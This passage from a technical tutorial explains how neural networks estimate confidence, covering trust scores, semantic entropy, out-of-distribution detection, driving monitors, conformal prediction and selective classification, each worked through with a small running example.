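The reviewer gave that last concern too little weight. Suppose we record x1 in units one tenth the size, so that 4 becomes 40, and adjust the network's weights so that every prediction stays the same. The input is now (40, 3), and its neighbours (60, 3) and (40, 7) are 20 and 4 away. The trust score of the wrong prediction rises from 0.5 to 5. The theorem does not help us choose the units, because it assumes that distance already reflects which label is more probable.

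### Confidence from a saliency map

The trust score needs training data, which the user of a finished network may not have. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that needs only the network. It makes many altered copies of the input and reports the share that keep the original label. A photograph has too many pixels for random changes to cover the range of similar images, so the method uses a saliency map to choose which pixels to alter.

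If A_j is the attribution of input j and x_j is its value, the method selects that input with probability

P(j) = |A_j / x_j| / Σ_k |A_k / x_k|

and replaces it with its baseline value. Jha and colleagues argue that A_j / x_j approximates how sensitive the output is to input j, so the method mostly tests changes that are likely to matter.

At (3, 1), integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give (0.9, −0.7). Dividing by the inputs gives 0.3 and −0.7, so the method picks x1 with probability 0.3 and x2 with probability 0.7. Replacing x1 with zero changes the label, and replacing x2 doesn't, so the confidence is 0.7. At (4, 3), where the network is wrong, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Only replacing x1 keeps the label, so the confidence is 0.4. The softmax gave both predictions the same score, but this method gives the correct one higher confidence.

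The 0.7 is a share of altered copies, though, and doesn't mean 70% of similar predictions are right. It also depends on the baseline. With (1, −2) as the baseline, the same formula gives the prediction at (3, 1) a confidence of about 0.90.

Jha and colleagues mostly tested the method on attacked or unfamiliar images. In one example, a sticker-like patch made a network label a photograph of a sailing boat as a banana. When they masked the pixels with the highest attributions, the network gave many of the altered copies the boat's label again, so confidence in the banana label was low. On a digit classifier, 70% of ordinary digits had a confidence above 0.85, compared with 19% of pictures of clothing. DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP, worked slightly better than integrated gradients, and plain gradients worked worst.

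These results don't show how well the method finds ordinary mistakes. In the published NeurIPS reviews (2019), one reviewer asked for the AUROC on misclassified examples and was not convinced that the method beats Platt scaling, an older method related to temperature scaling. Most developers have the held-out data that Platt scaling needs. Another reviewer doubted that attributions for photographs are concentrated on a few pixels, as the method requires, and warned that an attacker who knows about the saliency map could target it too.

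The method therefore relies on the saliency map to be faithful enough to identify the inputs that matter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which includes the method in a safety argument, notes that a developer would have to justify this assumption. An unfaithful map does less harm here than when a person reads it as an explanation, because the method runs the network on every altered copy. But if the map misses an important input, the method may rarely alter that input, and the confidence will be too high.

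### Language models

The probability that a language model gives to an exact answer is the product of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. For example, an answer made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, even when they are correct, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1.

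The probability of a wording also differs from the probability of its meaning. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. It answers "Canberra" five times, "The capital is Canberra" three times and "Sydney" twice. The most common wording makes up 50% of the answers, but 80% of the answers name Canberra.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to the detection of invented answers in 2024, works with meanings. A program samples several answers to the same question and groups those that imply each other, usually with the help of another language model. It then computes

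H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. For the ten answers about Australia, the three wordings have an entropy of 1.03, while the two meanings have an entropy of 0.50. If all ten answers meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero however much the wording varied.

The entropy would also be zero if all ten answers meant Sydney. The method detects answers that change between attempts, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, the same T as in temperature scaling. Users often raise or lower it to make the text more or less varied. When T is near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, and the entropy is low whether or not the answer is right.

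A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. This works even if the company running the model doesn't reveal token probabilities, and it can apply to a single claim in a long answer. But the model generates the percentage like the rest of its text, so the percentage may not match the token probabilities or the share of answers that are right. Testers can check the calibration of these percentages as they would for softmax scores.

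Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration in language models, which concerns predictions of the next piece of text, from semantic calibration, which concerns answers to questions. Citing 2025 work by Nakkiran and colleagues, they report that models are fairly well calibrated in both senses after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Calibration can worsen after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, or with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Many current chat models use both, so a calibration result for a pretrained model may not hold for the product built from it. Researchers have used temperature scaling with labelled examples, as for a classifier, to restore some of the lost calibration.

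### What a score means for one prediction

A confidence of 0.6 is a frequency claim, so it has to describe a group of predictions. The 100 inputs used for calibration show how much depends on the choice of group:

| Group | Accuracy in the group containing (3, 1) | Accuracy in the group containing (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 70% | 70% |
| Predictions with the same softmax score | 60% | 60% |
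| Predictions of the same label | 100% | 0% |

The softmax score of 0.599 is almost perfectly calibrated for its group, but the group contains both an input that the network always gets right and one that it always gets wrong. A user who saw only the predicted label would know more about these two predictions than one who saw only the score.

A group can be too small to be useful. Accuracy on a group of exact copies of one photograph would be the estimate we want for that photograph, but a new photograph has no labelled copies. The developer has to group it with other photographs and decide what counts as similar. Calibration by bins treats predictions as similar if their scores are close. The trust score uses the distance between inputs, and semantic entropy uses only repeated answers to one question.

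Dropout measures agreement among thinned networks, and Jha and colleagues' method measures how often altered copies of an input keep its label. Like most of these methods, neither counts how often predictions are right, but a developer can use histogram binning to turn any of the scores into a frequency of correct predictions. If 93% of the held-back predictions with trust scores near 2 are right, 93% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a new prediction with a trust score of 2 is right, provided the new input comes from the same distribution. Grouping the same prediction by its softmax score instead would give a different estimate.

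## Confidence scores on unfamiliar inputs

A network in use may meet inputs unlike anything in its training data, and ideally its confidence would then fall. In a ReLU network, the softmax score often rises instead. The running example has no biases, so multiplying both inputs by ten also multiplies the label scores by ten:

| Input | y1 | Softmax score for label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.2 | 0.60 |
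| (30, 10) | 2 | 0.98 |
| (300, 100) | 20 | 1 − 4 × 10^−18 |

The network's confidence score is practically 1 at (300, 100), even if its training data contained nothing near that point. Scores for wrong answers rise in the same way. The network wrongly assigns label 2 to (4, 3) with a score of 0.60 and to (400, 300) with a score of practically 1.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this behaviour is typical. For almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a label k such that

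e^(f_k(αx)) / Σ_r e^(f_r(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε

where f_k is the network's score for label k. As α grows, the confidence approaches 1.

The proof follows a straight line from the origin through x. A ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions, in each of which the scores are linear functions of the input. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot return to it and must eventually stay in a single region. In that region, the score for label k at the point αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the score's gradient and a_k is a constant. As α grows, the gap between the score with the largest v_k · x and the others widens, and the softmax turns this gap into a confidence close to 1.

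The theorem requires that no two labels have the same gradient within a region. The running example violates this condition, which Hein and colleagues consider very weak for a trained network. In two of its six activation patterns, both labels have a gradient of (0, 0). The scores tie at (6.5, 3.5) and still tie at (650, 350), where the softmax gives each label 0.5. These two patterns cover about 28% of the directions from the origin, and confidence approaches 1 in the other directions.

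Temperature scaling only shifts the effect to larger inputs. With the temperature of 2.1 from the previous section, the score at (30, 10) falls from 0.98 to 0.87, but the score at (300, 100) is still practically 1. Averaging several networks lowers confidence only where they disagree. The altered network in which N12 has no effect assigns label 1 with near certainty at both (300, 100) and (400, 300). Averaging it with the original network gives 0.5 for each label at (400, 300), but leaves the confidence at (300, 100) unchanged.

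Some other classifiers don't have this problem. A radial basis function network computes its scores from terms that shrink as the distance to each training example grows. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the softmax gives each of K labels a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues called it an important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee.

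The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range. To test whether the effect still matters for images, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For a digit classifier, the median factor was only 1.5. When they forced the pixel values back into the allowed range, 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. That percentage was even higher for three other datasets.

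### Training a network to be unsure

Hein and colleagues' remedy is to train the network on noise as well as real images. In their first method, CEDA, half of each training batch is noise images, and the network is trained to give every label the same probability on them. Their second, ACET, also alters each noise image slightly to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, then trains on the altered image. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed a similar method at about the same time, but used large collections of real images instead of noise.

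The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, so 10% is the lowest possible value.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

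Both methods work well on noise and fairly well on house numbers, without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. Neither helps with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images but show other kinds of object. The theorem also still applies to networks trained with ACET. ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

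### Calibration on corrupted images

Most distribution shifts are less extreme than noise. For example, a photo may be slightly out of focus but still have the same correct label. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested networks on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions got stronger. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the distorted versions of each test set.

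| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Networks with temperature scaling were well calibrated on undistorted images, and the scaling still helped under mild distortion, but ensembles were much better calibrated under strong distortion. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the improvement. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage does not seem to come simply from its size.

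A temperature that suits one distribution of inputs can fail on another. In the previous section, temperature scaling gave each of 40 copies of (1, −2) and 10 copies of (30, 22.5) a score of 0.807, close to the network's 80% accuracy on them. With 10 copies of (1, −2) and 40 of (30, 22.5), accuracy falls to 20%, but the score is still 0.807. Choosing a better temperature would require labelled examples from the new distribution.

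Ensembles were not the best calibrated in every test. Ovadia and colleagues also tested networks that predict whether people will click on an advertisement, and simulated a shift by replacing some of the input values at random. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.0% for ensembles, 9.7% for plain softmax and 11.3% with temperature scaling. In another test, networks trained to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences were also given sequences from 60 other kinds. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

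### Strange inputs and ordinary mistakes

A network can be wrong and sure on a strange input, or wrong and sure on an ordinary one. If we treat the 100 inputs from the previous section as ordinary, the running example does both:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | (1, −2), score 0.95 | (30, 22.5), score 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar input | (300, 100), score 1.00 | (400, 300), score 1.00 |

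A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag both inputs in the bottom row, even though the network gets one of them right, and would accept (30, 22.5), where the network is wrong. A perfect failure detector would flag the two inputs in the right-hand column.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that researchers often confuse detecting a classifier's mistakes with separating one dataset from another. Many papers present a score as a way to do the first but test it only on the second. It is also often unclear which images count as unfamiliar. If a classifier has learned to distinguish apes from bears, an ape of an unseen species and a meerkat could both count as unfamiliar, but only the ape has a correct label.

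Jaeger and colleagues therefore compared methods on the task of finding wrong predictions. For each possible cut-off, they discarded the predictions with lower scores and calculated the error rate of the rest. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Here is the calculation for four inputs to the running example, ranked by softmax score:

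| Input added | Score | Prediction | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0.95 | Right | 0 |
| (5, 4) | 0.69 | Wrong | 1/2 |
| (3, 1) | 0.60 | Right | 1/3 |
| (2.3, 1.7) | 0.55 | Wrong | 1/2 |

The AURC is 0.33. Ranking both correct predictions first would lower it to 0.21, and correcting the network's mistakes would lower it further. The measure includes the network's accuracy because some methods change how the network is trained. A method that made the network less accurate could create new errors that are easy to detect, and get a better AUROC while letting more mistakes through.

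Across six image datasets and several kinds of shift, Jaeger and colleagues found no specialised method that did better overall than softmax scores, either plain or averaged over dropout runs. On photographs from wildlife cameras, plain softmax had a lower (better) AURC, at 0.062, than three methods designed to detect errors, which ranged from 0.096 to 0.143. These three often performed poorly even on the datasets they were originally proposed for.

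Methods designed for unfamiliar inputs did better in the situations they were built for. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a late layer's outputs for an image are from its outputs for the training images, adjusted for how widely the training outputs spread. The table compares it with plain softmax for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | AURC, softmax | AURC, Mahalanobis distance |
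|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Distorted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Known labels, unseen kinds of object | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New labels, from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New labels, from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| New labels, house numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The distance did better on two of the three sets with new labels, where the network cannot be right, and worse on everything else. A developer who chose it after testing only on new labels would get a worse detector of ordinary mistakes.

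Rounding can also put the softmax score at a disadvantage. A computer using 64-bit numbers rounds the score at (300, 100) to exactly 1, so it cannot rank that prediction below any other. With the more common 32-bit numbers, this happens at much lower label scores. For one accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, switching from 32 to 64 bits raised the AUROC for finding errors from 86% to 95%. Some published comparisons may therefore have underestimated the softmax score.

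### What a detector can learn from ordinary inputs

Nobody can collect examples of everything a network might unexpectedly meet, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs usually has to learn from ordinary ones alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study when this is possible. If we leave aside mistakes about the labels of ordinary inputs, the error of a detector h is

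R(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)

Here α is the share of inputs in use that are unfamiliar, R_in is the share of ordinary inputs the detector flags, and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of ordinary and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

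Detection is not learnable without assumptions about the distributions of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, because they may overlap. Suppose half the ordinary images show daylight and half show dusk, while half the unfamiliar ones show dusk and half show night. If a fraction α of all images are unfamiliar, a detector that accepts dusk images has an error of α/2, and one that flags them has an error of (1 − α)/2. The better choice depends on whether α is more than one half, which a detector cannot learn from the training images.

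Fang and colleagues express the obstacle as a condition that any learnable case must satisfy:

min R = (1 − α)·min R_in + α·min R_out

In the example, accepting every image makes R_in zero, and flagging every image makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But at α = 1/2 the lowest possible error is 1/4, so the condition fails. A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so ranking inputs instead of choosing a cut-off doesn't remove the problem.

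Detection can fail even when ordinary and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, because any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the detector cannot determine whether inputs in a gap are ordinary or unfamiliar. For fully connected ReLU networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but the theorem does not show that a practical number of examples would be enough.

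Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the unknown distributions. The table shows which assumptions make detection learnable under the relaxed definition, and whether a developer could know in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy.

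| Assumption | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and the ordinary inputs fill a convex region | Not with two or more input values | No |
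| The same, and the ordinary inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

If a gap of more than τ separates ordinary inputs from unfamiliar ones, a detector can accept exactly the inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer ordinary ones as the training set grows. With τ = 5 and the four ordinary inputs from the running example as training data, this detector flags (300, 100) and (400, 300). It correctly accepts (30, 22.5), although the network gets that input wrong.

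The user has to know τ and choose a distance for which the gap exists. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is realistic when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style, such as photographs shown to a digit classifier. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more similar and may overlap, in which case detection may not be learnable. Detection can also be learnable when there are finitely many possible distributions of ordinary inputs, provided that for each one a single detector is close to the best possible on ordinary inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

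### Monitors for driving networks

A monitor runs alongside a driving network and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely, so that a person or a simpler program can take over. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor that uses an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses each camera image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from images of normal driving, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately. The monitor's score is the reconstruction error, typically the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. *DeepGuard* (2021) uses the same principle.

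A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an input is familiar. Suppose an autoencoder for the running example stores only one number, and can rebuild only points on the line through (0, 0) and (3, 1). It rebuilds (300, 100) perfectly, even though that point is far from the training data. It turns (4, 3) into (4.5, 1.5), with an average squared error of 1.25, so (4, 3) looks more suspicious despite being nearer to the training data. Autoencoders for images are more complicated, but they can also rebuild some images that weren't in their training data.

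In simulation, SelfOracle's score often rose well before the car misbehaved, and its warnings were still useful about six seconds ahead. The researchers advise caution about this result because they designed the tracks so that driving conditions got steadily worse. A sudden hazard might give much less warning. SelfOracle also predicted failures more accurately than DeepRoad's method for checking input images, with fewer false alarms and less computation.

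ThirdEye, a later monitor, examines saliency maps of the driving network instead of camera images. It turns each map into a score by averaging its pixels or by measuring how well an autoencoder rebuilds it, as *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains. An unusual map may reveal that the network is responding to something odd in an image that otherwise looks normal. The 2024 paper compares both monitors with estimates of the driving network's uncertainty. All of these monitors can work without examples of failures, but none directly checks whether the steering is right.

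*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trains a second network to predict the size of the first network's steering errors. This monitor warns the driver if the predicted error exceeds five degrees. It worked better with saliency maps as input than with camera images. Because it is trained on actual errors, it can also learn to recognise mistakes on ordinary roads, but the training requires recordings in which the correct steering angle is known.

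A monitor's usefulness also depends on how common failures are. Suppose a failure follows one in every 1,000 stretches of driving, and a monitor detects 90% of failures but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other stretches. In 1,000 stretches it would raise about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. If failures followed one stretch in ten, as they might on a simulated track full of added hazards, two thirds of its alarms would be correct. SelfOracle's evaluation relies partly on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, so the monitor may score better in simulation than it would on ordinary roads.

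## Guarantees on average and guarantees for each kind of input

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be badly wrong for one class of situations. Suppose a network that looks for pedestrians in street images makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.9:

| Images | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Night | 100 | 45 | 45% |
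| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The calibration error is zero because exactly 90% of the predictions are right. But fewer than half are right at night, and the user can't tell this from the score. Calibration is a marginal property, meaning it holds on average over all inputs. A conditional guarantee holds within each group of inputs, or even at each input.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label and guarantees how often the set includes the correct one. Statisticians call this frequency coverage, which has nothing to do with neuron coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained network. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it for classifiers:

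1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage.
2. Take n labelled examples that the network did not see in training. Score each one as 1 minus the softmax output for its correct label.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new input, return every label whose own score, 1 minus its softmax output, is at most q.

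We can try this on the 100 inputs used earlier to measure the running example's calibration. Label 1 is correct for all of them. With α = 0.2, k is 80.8 rounded up to 81, and the 81st smallest score is 0.599.

| Input | Copies | Score of the correct label | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 40 | 0.047 | {1} |
| (3, 1) | 30 | 0.401 | {1, 2} |
| (4, 3) | 20 | 0.599 | {1, 2} |
| (30, 22.5) | 10 | 0.953 | {2} |

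The sets include label 1 for 90 of the 100 inputs, more than the required 80%. With α = 0.1, k is 91 and q rises to 0.953, so every set contains both labels. The sets then always include the correct label, but the user can't use them to work out which label is correct.

The proof of the guarantee assumes only exchangeability, which means that every order of the n examples and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the score of the new input's correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. Its rank is therefore at most k with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. If the rank is at most k, the score is no larger than q, and the set includes the correct label. Ties can only increase the probability that the set includes it.

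The proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. If the scores are random noise, the sets contain random labels, but enough of them to reach the target coverage. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that, for a 90% target, a particular calibration set of 1,000 examples typically gives a true coverage between 88% and 92%. By the same formula, 100 examples give roughly 84% to 96%.

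The day and night figures are compatible with this guarantee. In that example, a correct label scores 0.1 if the network predicted it and 0.9 otherwise. With a target of 89%, k is 891, and 900 of the scores are 0.1, so q is 0.1 and each set contains only the predicted label. On new images with the same proportions, coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets the target even though coverage at night is 45%. In the running example, the set for (30, 22.5) always omits the correct label.

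### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that a method must give uninformative answers if its guarantee has to hold at every input and for every possible distribution, when inputs are so varied that the same one never occurs twice. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a short proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

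For any input x and label y, we can alter the distribution slightly so that, with a tiny probability ε, the input is exactly x and the label is y. Under the altered distribution, y is always the correct label at x, so the method must include y at x with probability at least 1 − α. But all n examples come from the original distribution with probability at least 1 − nε, so the change almost never affects the method's output. Under the original distribution, the method must therefore also include y at x with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Because ε can be as small as we like, this probability must be at least 1 − α.

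The same argument applies to every other label. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.1, the sets must contain at least 900 labels on average at each input. A program that ignores the input and returns all the labels 90% of the time and none otherwise does just as well. If the output can be any number instead of a label, the expected length of the interval is infinite. These results hold even when the actual distribution is simple, because the method has to work for every other distribution too.

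A guarantee at every input is possible when inputs repeat. If we calibrate separately on each of the four inputs in the running example, again with α = 0.2, the method returns {1} for (1, −2) and (3, 1) and both labels for (4, 3) and (30, 22.5). Every set now includes the correct label, and the network is wrong on exactly the inputs that get two labels. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to digital photographs, because the number of possible ones is finite. But with a target of 90%, separate calibration would need at least nine labelled copies of a photograph before it could leave out any label.

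A weaker requirement is coverage within every group above a certain size. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A developer can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the failures fall in one group of 10%, that group still has 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can achieve the guarantee with shorter intervals than this.

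A guarantee for every group must also hold for arbitrary collections of inputs, such as those whose outcomes happened to be unusual. If no input repeats, a sample can't show whether such a collection is a coincidence or a real group. The method therefore has to allow for unusual outcomes for every input.

Limiting the groups to those with a simple description can help. Barber and colleagues measure how rich a collection of groups is by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If each group consists of all inputs within some distance of a centre, the VC dimension is one more than the number of input values. They prove that with n examples, no method can do better than the simple approach if the dimension is 2n + 2 or more. If the dimension is far below n times the smallest group's share, intervals close to the best possible can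 be achieved. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so by this calculation 75,000 examples would be too few to improve on the simple approach for every group of photographs with similar pixels.

### Groups named in advance

If the developer defines a few non-overlapping groups, calibrating each one separately gives a guarantee for each. With α = 0.1, the day images in our example still get sets containing only the predicted label. At night, 55 of the 100 scores are 0.9, so q is 0.9 and every set contains both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Separate calibration does not make the network more accurate at night, but it lets the user see that the night predictions are unreliable.

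Each group needs its own labelled examples. With fewer than nine, a method with a 90% target has to return every label, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 for most purposes. If one image in ten was taken at night, a random sample would need about 10,000 images to include 1,000 night images. A developer can also calibrate separately for each correct label, so that a medical classifier's sets include "cancer" for at least 95% of the patients who have it. This also requires enough examples of each label.

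Separate calibration becomes impractical when groups overlap. Ten yes-or-no properties, such as night and rain, define 1,024 combinations, which would need about a million images. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid this by starting from another way to write the impossible goal. Coverage equals 1 − α at every input exactly when

E[f(X) · (C − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f

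where C is 1 if the set includes the correct label and 0 if it does not. Requiring this only for constant functions gives the marginal guarantee. Requiring it also for functions that are 1 inside a named group and 0 outside gives a guarantee for each of those groups, even if they overlap.

The method replaces the single threshold q with one that depends on the input, such as a basic value plus one adjustment for night and another for rain. For each candidate label of a new input, it adds that label's score to the calibration data and refits the threshold. It keeps the label if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold. With m groups, coverage in group G is at least 1 − α and at most

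1 − α + m / ((n + 1) · P(G))

where P(G) is the group's share of all inputs. For 20 groups and a group with a 10% share, 1,000 examples allow coverage to exceed the target by up to 20 percentage points, so with a 90% target the upper bound says nothing. With 10,000 examples, the excess is at most 2 points. A version that makes some choices at random achieves the target exactly, whatever the number of examples. The stronger guarantee can still require large sets, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that this method's sets were significantly larger than optimal in its experiments.

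Multicalibration corrects the confidence scores instead of returning sets. It requires that, within every group in a chosen collection, about 90% of the predictions with a score of 0.9 are right, and similarly for other scores. The usual procedure finds a group and a score that violate this condition, corrects the score for that group, and repeats. In our example, the score of 0.9 becomes 0.95 for day images and 0.45 for night images. With only two labels, a score of 0.45 means that the other label is slightly more likely to be right at night.

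*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that multicalibration is possible for any collection of large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. The collection can include every large group that a certain type of simple program can pick out, so nobody has to list the groups. However, each combination of group and score needs examples. If we divide 100 night predictions evenly into ten score ranges, each accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

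### Groups nobody named

A guarantee for night images is still an average over night images. If 20% of them show unlit streets, 90% coverage at night could mean 100% on lit streets and 50% on unlit ones. In general, if a group without its own guarantee makes up a share w of a larger group with coverage 1 − α, the smaller group's coverage can be as low as 1 − α/w, or zero if w is no larger than α. With a 90% target, the sets could be wrong for every image in a group that makes up 10% of the night images.

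More data from the same source may not correct this. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) gives examples in which a straight line is the wrong model because the true relationship is curved or the noise varies from input to input. Coverage at particular inputs can then stay far from the target even with unlimited data.

Some checks don't require anyone to name groups. Angelopoulos and Bates describe one that sorts inputs by the size of their sets and reports the lowest coverage for any size. In the running example with α = 0.2, coverage is 80% for sets with one label and 100% for sets with two. The lowest coverage equals the 80% target, so the check does not reveal that the set for (30, 22.5) is always wrong.

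*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) instead limits an average that gives more weight to high error rates. In the day and night example, the sets fail for 5% of day images and 55% of night images. The ordinary average is 10%, but the square root of the average squared error rate is 18%. The two would be equal if the sets failed equally often by day and night. Limiting the weighted average discourages large differences between groups, but a small group can still have a high error rate without raising the average much.

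### When exchangeability fails

Even the marginal guarantee can fail under distribution shift. If half the images in deployment show night instead of a tenth, coverage falls from 90% to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%.

When only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can correct for it by weighting each calibration example by how much more or less common inputs like it have become, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) does. Here each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each day image a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Correct predictions then make up only 70% of the total weight, so a 90% target raises q to 0.9 and every set contains both labels. This restores average coverage for the new mix, again by returning uninformative sets.

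The developer has to know the weights or estimate them. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies the simpler case where only the shares of known groups change. Its guarantee requires each group to be common enough to appear in the calibration data. The method of Gibbs and colleagues covers many possible shifts at once, but the developer has to specify those shifts in advance. These corrections don't help if the relationship between images and labels changes, or if night images from a new city look different from those in the calibration set.

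### Letting the network abstain

Selective classification lets a network decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold τ, so that a person can decide instead. It aims to limit the selective risk, which is the error rate among the predictions the network does make:

P(prediction is wrong | confidence ≥ τ)

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to use held-back examples to choose a threshold that keeps this risk below a target with high probability. The guarantee still applies only to the average over all the inputs the network answers.

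With a threshold of 0.75, the network in the running example answers 50 of the 100 inputs, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But for inputs where x2 is positive, accuracy falls from 50% to zero, because the network abstains on (3, 1), which it classifies correctly, and answers (30, 22.5), which it classifies incorrectly. For inputs where x2 is negative, accuracy is 100% with or without the threshold.

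In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found similar effects on five datasets, each with a known spurious feature. They divided each dataset into groups by label and spurious feature. One group, for example, was patients who have fluid around a lung but no medical device in the X-ray. The table shows what happened to the group with the lowest initial accuracy as the network abstained more often.

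| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Medical device | Rose and fell |
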